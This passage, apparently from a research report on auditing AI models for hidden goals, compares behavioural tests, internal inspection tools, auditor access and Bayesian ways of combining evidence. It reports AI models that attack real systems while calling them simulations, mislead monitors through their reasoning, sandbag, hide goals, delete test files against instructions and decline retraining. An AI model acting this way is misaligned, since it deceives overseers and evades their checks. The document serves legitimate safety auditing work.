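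Reasoning text can also mislead automated monitors. Anthropic's offline monitor flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, but about 50 percent when it saw only the actions and their results. Reasoning helped in a third incident, where the monitor caught an internal research model's attack only because the model eventually wrote about the harm. An auditor can guard against both problems by running the monitor with and without the reasoning and examining any transcript that either version flags.

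### When suspicion of a test makes behavior worse

In these incidents, Mythos 5 justified real attacks by calling them part of a simulation, whereas the usual concern about evaluation awareness is that a model behaves better when it suspects a test. In a simulated reconstruction, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of 150 runs, compared with 31 percent for Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated. Because the environment was in fact simulated, Anthropic is unsure how far these rates apply to real situations.

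A model that suspects a scenario is staged may therefore behave carefully because it thinks its conduct is being tested, or recklessly because it thinks nobody can be hurt. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found a similar division in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. Its compliance with the test requests was 24 to 46 percentage points higher when, in its reasoning, it treated the request as a test of ability than when it treated the request as a test of safety.

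In suppression experiments, if suppressing awareness makes a model less careful in some scenarios and less reckless in others, the average may hardly change even though both effects are large. Auditors should therefore report the two kinds of scenario separately. They should also test models in situations that resemble an exercise but give clear signs of being real. Anthropic's cybersecurity tests had not covered this combination before the incidents.

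### Objections to the internal evidence

Steering a model along the direction that contrasts a test with an ordinary conversation may change its friendliness as well as its awareness of being tested. Aranguri and Bloom identified this problem, and Anthropic partly confirmed it. A friendlier model might comply more often for that reason alone. Control directions built from unrelated text, such as a sentence about a train, do not rule this out because they have nothing to do with friendliness either. A better control would make the model more conversational without changing any reference to tests.

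The model might also detect the steering. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven open-weight models to report when someone had added a vector to their activations. The best model detected 95.5 percent of vectors for concepts outside its training and named the right concept 71.2 percent of the time. These models were trained specifically for this task, but if a released model had a similar ability, steering meant to suppress its awareness of a test could alert it that it was being tested in another way.

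The best evidence that steering can work comes from a model whose deployment behavior was already known. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, researchers trained a model to add type hints, a kind of annotation in Python code, when it recognized a test and to leave them out in ordinary use. Steering suppressed this awareness and made the model behave during tests as it would in deployment. But the researchers had planted the awareness and its effect on behavior, so the result doesn't establish how completely steering removes awareness that arises in ordinary training.

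There is also evidence of this problem from outside Anthropic. ram bharadwaj describes work by Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, which found that newer open-weight models more often produce text about being tested, and that this inflates their measured safety.

The decoded text may also be wrong. In one audit, an investigating model asked Mythos 5 whether it would consent to retraining. Mythos 5 calmly declined and wrote that it would not resort to sabotage, but the NLA produced phrases about weighing sabotage and treating the company as an adversary. The model did nothing that matched these phrases. Anthropic warns against reading them as the model's real position, because the conversation was about autonomy and retraining, and an NLA could produce such phrases by association.

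Agreement between tools helps, but when they disagree, auditors can't always tell which one is wrong. When Mythos Preview deleted a test file against instructions, the verbalizer repeatedly described concern about a grader, but the SAE showed no grader feature. The researchers trusted the verbalizer because its descriptions recurred over many tokens, and they suspected that the SAE lacked the right feature. That is plausible, but if auditors always explain a missing signal this way, the SAE can never provide evidence against the verbalizer. Auditors should decide beforehand what result would make them reject an interpretation.

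### Who checks the developer

Most of this evidence comes from the company that built the models, chose the tests and judged the results. Outsiders can repeat the general method on open-weight models. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, for example, uses probes to find awareness of tests and steering to increase or reduce it. But outsiders can't do this for Mythos 5 without access to its activations.

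Outside evaluations may also be narrow. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, assessed Mythos 5.2 before release, but only for its ability to do AI research. It used the same kind of interface that customers use, along with some information from Anthropic. METR drafted its summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved it. The assessment is useful evidence about the model's abilities, but it does not check Anthropic's readings of awareness.

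The incident investigation gives METR much more access. Under its agreement with Anthropic, METR can examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information. Before the investigation was complete, staff collecting material for METR found a group of runs with internet access that Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed. Those runs contained the fourth incident.

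## Costs, order of work and combining the evidence

Few outside auditors get the access that METR received for the incident investigation, and nobody has time to use every method described so far. Auditors therefore have to choose methods based partly on the resources each one requires.

### What each method costs

Few figures have been published. Most of those in the table come from *Inspect Petri*, Meridian Labs' guide to the automated auditor Petri; Karvonen and colleagues' work on prompt edits; and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' work on NLAs.

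| Method | Cost to prepare | Cost to use |
|---|---|---|
| Level-set search | A simulator and a behavior function | One to three hours per search on a consumer computer, for simple robots |
| Full Petri audit | None | A few hours for more than 170 scenarios of up to 30 turns; price unknown |
| Prompt edits with CHIVE | None | $1–2 per behavior, plus the cost of running the audited model |
| Linear probe | Labeled examples; price unknown | Very little per token |
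| SAE | Unknown | Little per token, plus time to interpret features |
| NLA | 1.5 days on 16 H100 processors, for a model with 27 billion parameters | About 500 tokens of text per activation |

In a Petri audit, the auditing model usually uses the most tokens, because it rereads the whole conversation at every turn. If each turn adds 500 tokens, it reads 232,500 tokens over 30 turns but 60,000 over 15, so halving the length cuts the total by about three-quarters. But short audits can miss what happens in long working sessions, as Anthropic found with Mythos Preview. Caching also reduces the cost, because providers can charge less for text the model has already processed. In CHIVE, it cut the price of the experiments on one behavior from about $2.60 to $0.96. Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* advises against saving money on the auditing model or the judge. A weak auditor is the most common cause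 of disappointing results, and a weak judge's scores can be noisy enough to hide real differences between models.

CHIVE has more room for savings. Checking each explanation with five judgments cost $0.75, and Karvonen and colleagues think one would probably be enough. Another investigating model also produced successful investigations at less than a tenth of the price. The measured effects of that model's edits remain valid because they come from rerunning the audited model, not from the investigating model's judgment.

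NLAs take a lot of computation to train and use. The 1.5 days in the table amount to 576 processor-hours and cover only the reinforcement learning, not the earlier training on written descriptions. Explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce about 5 million tokens of text, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider doing this for much longer transcripts impractical. An auditor who samples 300 tokens would have only about 150,000 tokens of explanation to read, but might miss the parts of the transcript that matter.

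Auditors can sometimes spread the cost of training an NLA over several models. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an NLA trained for one model reconstructs the activations of lightly fine-tuned versions of that model almost as well. There seems to be no comparable published cost for training an SAE, but the blue team in the sandbagging game decided that training one for each model would take too long.

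Staff time may cost more than computing. Teams in the auditing games spent from 1.5 to 240 hours, and false alarms can take up much of that time. In the trial sandbagging game, an automated reader flagged 73 passages from a benign model. Checking them at ten minutes each would take about 12 of the team's 40 person-hours.

A good reconstruction score doesn't prevent false alarms either. *How robust are natural language autoencoders?* describes NLAs first trained on entirely implausible statements about what a model was thinking. After further training, they reconstructed activations nearly as well as ordinary NLAs, but 99.3 percent of their statements were still implausible.

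### The dispute over access

Internal inspection also requires the developer's permission. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need access to a model's internals (white-box access) because a limited number of queries can reveal failures but can't rule them out without further assumptions. White-box access lets auditors look for failures more efficiently by using gradients, which measure how small changes to an input or activation would change the output. It also lets them fine-tune the model to bring out dormant abilities. Casper, Ezell and colleagues also call for "outside-the-box" access to materials such as training data, source code and the developer's own test results.

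One of its examples concerns a model that might pander to users' political views. Suppose no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user had claimed to be liberal or conservative. This would be better evidence against pandering than a set of answers that showed none, because a model can't respond to something it doesn't represent. But a capable language model almost certainly represents what a user has just told it, and this doesn't show that it panders. Few capable models could therefore pass this test, even if they treated all users alike.

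*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (FAR.AI's deception team, 2026) argues more narrowly that a language model monitoring another model must be capable enough to notice deception and trustworthy enough to report it. The team built a monitor that judged nearly all transcripts accurately but always labeled its own help with bioweapons as safe. A linear probe can't collude like this because it has no goals. The team concedes that a probe may detect the wrong property or fail on unfamiliar inputs, and recommends using both kinds of method.

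Another of FAR.AI's test models always uses the word "incidentally" when answering physics questions, and convincingly denies having this goal. Every physics answer contains evidence of the goal, and a comparison with another model's answers would probably reveal it, though FAR.AI presents this as a case where a model's outputs may contain no evidence of a secret goal. Questioning the model fails, but questioning is only one behavioral method. FAR.AI also cites the black-box team that failed in the first auditing game, but that team lacked the training data as well as access to the model's internals.

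Black-box tools did best in *AuditBench* and in the secret-keeping tests that compared them with white-box tools, and activation readers did not improve CHIVE's predictions. But probes gave the right indication about Cedar when its transcripts looked innocent, so the case for internal access is strongest when a model may be controlling what its answers reveal. The poor average results of white-box tools are a reason to use them selectively, but not to deny auditors access to them.

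Giving auditors access also creates security risks and extra work for developers. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that even the probabilities a model gives to its output tokens can reveal details of its size and architecture. An auditor who can fine-tune a model or examine its safety filters may learn how to bypass those filters, and this knowledge would help attackers if it leaked. Companies also need staff to set up the safeguards and supervise the work.

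Casper and colleagues propose letting auditors run white-box tools through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers. Auditors could develop their tests on a mock model and then submit them to run on the real one, or work in a secure room at the company, much as nuclear inspectors work on site. Contracts could forbid disclosure, as they do in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors may be a smaller risk than employees, whom competitors regularly try to hire. But they acknowledge that withholding the weights isn't always enough, because an auditor might reconstruct them from other information. In 2024, designing an interface that was both secure and flexible was still an open problem.

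### What outside auditors get in 2026

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators could usually query a model and sometimes read its written reasoning, but not examine its internals. Evaluators often had days instead of weeks to do their work. They had about one week for Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes access to internals, source code and training data as "highly limited" and dependent on the developer. METR's assessment of Mythos 5.2 later that year used an interface like the one customers use.

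The European code requires "appropriate" access but does not define it. Charnock and colleagues make the term more concrete by defining three levels of access. The first allows queries and provides minimal information about the model. The second adds limited access to internals, some fine-tuning and more information, and the third gives full access to activations and gradients. The fine-tuning allowed at the second level could be enough for training on one correct demonstration, the most effective method in the sandbagging game.

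Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31. A Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes the accord as nonbinding. Hiring an auditor doesn't determine what the auditor may examine, so a published audit should state what access and how much time the auditors had. Finding no problems after a week of queries is much weaker evidence than finding none after a month with the weights and training data.

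### An order of work

With limited time, an auditor could work in this order:

1. Sample behavior broadly. Begin with a few scenarios and check that the audit itself worked. Petri has scores for an auditor that failed or got stuck in a loop, and those runs say little about the audited model. Then run the full set. This is cheap, and there is no need to look inside a model for a flaw that it shows openly.
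2. Read the worst cases. If five runs of one scenario score 1, 1, 1, 1 and 9 for bad behavior, Petri by default reports their average, 2.6. Auditors can make it report the maximum instead. They should then read the highest-scoring transcripts in full, because averages hid two of the three saboteurs in the third auditing game.
3. Search around anything odd. Level-set search can find where a robot's behavior begins to change. For a language model, editing one detail of the prompt and running it again costs little and can often identify a cause that is visible in the prompt.
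4. Inspect the internals where rival explanations remain. A low score may come from inability or from deliberate underperformance, and a refusal may depend on whether the model suspects a test. Before looking, write down what each explanation predicts about the activations.
5. Intervene. Steer the model, patch its activations or fine-tune it to check that it uses what the tool found, and compare the effect with controls.
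6. Run new behavioral tests of whatever the inspection suggested, in situations that played no part in forming the hypothesis.

Inspection comes fourth partly because auditors rarely need it to come up with an explanation. Karvonen and colleagues expect that a leading language model can nearly always produce an approximately correct explanation of an odd behavior within 10 to 100 guesses. They think internal tools are more useful for generating hypotheses when an auditor has thousands of transcripts to scan and no particular behavior to explain.

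Auditors should also check whether asking the model directly would have produced the same finding. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether an NLA can reveal what a model represents but can't or won't state, such as the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English. As a check, the researchers also put the question to the model itself, in 32 different wordings. An auditor who skips this check may use an NLA unnecessarily, to learn something the model would have disclosed if asked.

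The order should change with the circumstances. An auditor who has the training data should search it early, because one team solved the first auditing game this way without any internal inspection. The auditor should reserve time for the last two steps. The blue team in the sandbagging game lacked time for them when it dropped its correct verdict on Oak. If the model is likely to recognize tests, the auditor should measure this before relying on clean results from the first three steps.

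### Working out a verdict with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine a clean behavioral audit with a worrying internal reading. In terms of odds, it is

odds after the result = odds before × P(result | hidden aim) / P(result | no hidden aim)

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden aim, so the odds are 0.1 to 0.9. A model with such an aim passes the behavioral audit with probability 0.4, and one without it passes with probability 0.95. If the model passes, the odds become 0.1 × 0.4 to 0.9 × 0.95, or 0.04 to 0.855, so the probability of a hidden aim falls to about 4.5 percent.

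The auditor then applies an internal tool that raises an alarm for 60 percent of models with a hidden aim and 10 percent of models without one. The tool raises an alarm for this model, which multiplies the odds of a hidden aim by 0.6/0.1 = 6 and brings the probability to about 22 percent. The model is still probably harmless, but a hidden aim is now more than twice as likely as it was before the audit began.

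Now suppose a model with a hidden aim always recognizes the behavioral tests and behaves well in them. A clean result is then equally likely with or without the aim, so the probability of a hidden aim stays at 10 percent.

| Evidence so far | If the tests are informative | If the model recognizes them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| Clean behavioral audit | 4.5% | 10% |
| Clean audit, then an internal alarm | 22% | 40% |
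| Clean audit, then no internal alarm | 2.0% | 4.7% |

In an intermediate case, a model with a hidden aim might recognize half of all audits and pass those as often as a harmless model would. Its overall chance of passing would be 0.675, and the alarm would give 32 percent. The awareness rates in Anthropic's system cards can't directly replace the assumed rate of one half, because they don't establish how often awareness changes what the model does.

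The result also depends heavily on the tool's error rates. If the tool raised false alarms on 30 percent of harmless models instead of 10, the probability of a hidden aim after the same alarm and an informative clean audit would be only 8.6 percent. If it detected just 16 percent of hidden aims, as one result with distilled models suggests it might, and kept its 10 percent false-alarm rate, the probability would be 7 percent. An auditor can estimate the detection rate from models with planted flaws, but needs harmless models to estimate the false-alarm rate. *AuditBench* has none, and the final sandbagging game had only three. Reporting a range is therefore better than reporting a single probability.

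### When inspection is worth paying for

Inspection is worth doing only if some result would change the decision. Suppose releasing a model with a hidden aim would do 20 times as much damage as delaying the release, and a delay would prevent all of that damage. Delaying is then better whenever the probability of a hidden aim exceeds 1 in 20, or 5 percent. After the clean behavioral audit, the probability is 4.5 percent, so the developer would release the model. An alarm from the internal inspection would raise the probability to 22 percent, and the developer would delay instead.

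The auditor should expect the tool to raise an alarm about 12 percent of the time, and 78 percent of those alarms to be false. Inspection can still save money. Without it, the expected damage from release is 0.045 × 20, or about 0.89 times the cost of a delay. If the developer delays after an alarm and releases otherwise, the expected cost of delays and missed aims together falls to about 0.48. The inspection is therefore worth up to about 0.41 times the cost of a delay. If a delay costs $1 million, the inspection is worth doing if it costs less than roughly $410,000, including staff time.

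If the damage from release were only three times the cost of a delay, the threshold would be 33 percent. The decision would then be the same with or without an alarm, so the auditor could spend the money on something else.

### Why overlapping evidence can't be multiplied

The calculation above assumes that, once we know whether the model has a hidden aim, the behavioral result doesn't affect how likely the internal alarm is. Suppose the auditor adds a second internal tool with the same error rates, and it also raises an alarm. Multiplying the odds by 6 again would raise the probability of a hidden aim from 22 to 63 percent. But if the second tool always agrees with the first, the probability stays at 22 percent.

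The correct calculation uses the probability of the second alarm given the first. Suppose that, among models that set off the first tool, the second flags 80 percent of those with a hidden aim and 50 percent of those without. Its alarm multiplies the odds of a hidden aim by 1.6, which raises the probability to 31 percent.

Internal tools often give overlapping evidence because they read the same activations. An NLA and an SAE might both respond to a conversation about sabotage, even if the model doesn't intend to commit any. Karvonen and colleagues found that some hints in NLA explanations only repeat the transcript. An auditor who counts such a hint as separate evidence counts the transcript twice.

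Repeated behavioral tests have the same problem. If we treated five clean runs of the same scenarios as independent, they would lower the probability of a hidden aim from 10 percent to about 0.15 percent. But a model that recognizes the scenarios once will probably recognize them every time, so the last four runs may add almost no evidence.

Choosing the most worrying of many readings also exaggerates the evidence. Suppose an auditor tries ten independent readings with the error rates above and reports that at least one was positive. This would be true for 65 percent of harmless models and nearly all models with a hidden aim, so it multiplies the odds of a hidden aim by only about 1.5. After the clean audit, that raises the probability from 4.5 to 6.7 percent. The auditor should report how many readings were taken and how many were negative.

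New behavioral tests are valuable at the end of an audit because they can fail for different reasons than an activation reader. Suppose the internal alarm suggests a particular aim, and the auditor designs a realistic situation in which a model with that aim would misbehave half the time and a harmless one 2 percent of the time. Misbehavior would raise the probability that the model has the aim from 22 to about 88 percent, and good behavior would lower it to about 13 percent. These figures assume that the model doesn't recognize the situation as a test, which the auditor should also check.
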